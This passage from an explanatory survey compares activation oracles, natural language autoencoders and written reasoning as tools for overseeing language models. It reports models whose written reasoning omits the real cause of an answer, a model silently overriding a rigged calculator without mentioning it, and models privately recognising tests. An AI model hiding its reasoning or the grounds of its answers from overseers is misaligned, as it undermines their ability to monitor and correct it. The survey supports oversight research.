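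They also tested whether the oracle responds to a change of context. They wrote pairs of problems in which one version lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool, and inserted the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning on both versions. They gave the oracle the activations at those words and asked whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. The activations at those words may not have contained the missing information, but the oracle's answers did not indicate this. It also reported missing information in 59 per cent of the complete problems.

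Even a correct answer from an oracle may reveal little about the model's state. The oracle learns to reconstruct nearby words from an activation, so it can answer from those words without detecting anything else. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. When this happens, a person could learn as much by reading the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced vague and invented answers by using better training questions and activations from several layers. They also found a simple way to check answers by asking the oracle the same question ten times. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent when the researchers kept only the cases where at least eight of the ten answers agreed, but these made up only 19.4 per cent of the total. This check might miss a mistake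 that the oracle makes consistently, such as "the number 10".

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Oracles need training questions with known answers. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by training two models together, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short description, and the reconstructor produces a vector $\hat{h}$ from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small. The reconstructed vectors captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

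The descriptions have led to useful discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users who wrote in English. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

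The researchers could also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and converted both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

However, the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. A reader can check claims about the text against the text, but has no such check for claims about what the model believes.

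Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is correct. If a verbaliser always wrote "lie" for activations that represent jokes and "joke" for those that represent lies, the reconstructor could learn the swapped code and rebuild every vector perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on ordinary summaries, which makes such a swap unlikely, but a swap would not lower the reconstruction score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore evaluates each claim in a description separately.

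*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B could identify an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model had but did not report when asked. But accuracy on historical periods rose early in the autoencoder's training and then fell while reconstruction continued to improve, as one would expect if reconstructing activations and describing them informatively are different goals. The paper also cites a 2026 result that several such tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

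In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed the growth of false claims by changing the training goal to consider all the activations that fit a description instead of a single one.

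A verbaliser can in principle read codes that a linear probe cannot, such as the truth code. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a network this flexible can also draw conclusions the original model did not. This is the problem behind premise 3, and here the decoder is as large as the model it reads.

### The reasoning a model writes out

Many language models write intermediate steps before they answer. This text is much easier to inspect than activation vectors because people already know what its words mean. It is also part of the computation, since the model uses its earlier words to produce the next ones.

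Suppose a model writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 17 × 24 = 408. To test whether it uses the first step, a researcher can change 340 to 350 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 418, the model relied on the written step. If it is still 408, the model may have worked out the answer in its activations or corrected the error.

The second outcome is possible because the model performs a full pass through its layers for every word, and the text does not record that work. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations and an attribution graph both indicated that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

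Written reasoning can also omit the cause of an answer. Jakkli and colleagues found prompts where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen 3 32B's answer, but the model's reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the preference. A researcher would have to compare answers with and without the hint to discover its influence.

A model's written text and descriptions of its activations can each miss signs that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two on 16 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In ten of them, the descriptions suggested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested. In seven of those ten, this recognition never appeared in the model's text. On a test about blackmail, however, the suspicion appeared more often in the text than in the descriptions, perhaps because the researchers described activations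 at only 50 words per transcript.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Earlier that year, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight methods might weaken. Bauer and colleagues note that people can often learn as much from a model's written reasoning as from an oracle. They expect oracles to be most valuable when much of the computation never appears in text, but then people also lose an easy way to check the oracle's answers.

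### Choosing a method and judging it

These methods are useful for different purposes.

| Purpose | Rules about context | Descriptions of activations | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting behaviour | accurate for the belief formula within the contexts tested; moderate for the assistant axis | no better than the transcript for predicting the effects of prompt edits | useful when the answer depends on the written steps |
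| Changing behaviour | steering, or a minimum position on the axis | edited descriptions, with mixed success | edited steps, if the model uses them |
| Explaining one decision | shows a general tendency | suggests causes to test | suggests causes, but may omit the real one |
| Giving a guarantee | no | no | no |

None of them gives a guarantee, as a compact proof does, because the evidence for each comes from a sample of contexts.

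In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued for judging research by practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that stand in for the real problem. It also recommends trying simple methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, before inventing new ones. Neel Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda does not see a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

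The work on oracles shows the value of this approach. The first results, mostly from models in which researchers had planted secrets, looked promising. Tests on ordinary reasoning then revealed invented answers and text inversion. Bauer and colleagues used these findings to improve the training.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers will pursue scores on practical tasks instead of understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. Bazzani and Mossing's results partly support this concern, since one score improved while more useful abilities declined. But they discovered the decline by adding practical tests with known answers, which suggests that researchers should use many such tests, including some that the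 tool's builders could not access.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a more basic objection, that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. The tensor product formula is a smaller example from this field. When Smolensky published it, no practical test could have shown its value for editing the activations of a large language model. This is a reason to keep funding some theoretical work, though one success chosen in hindsight cannot show how much to fund.
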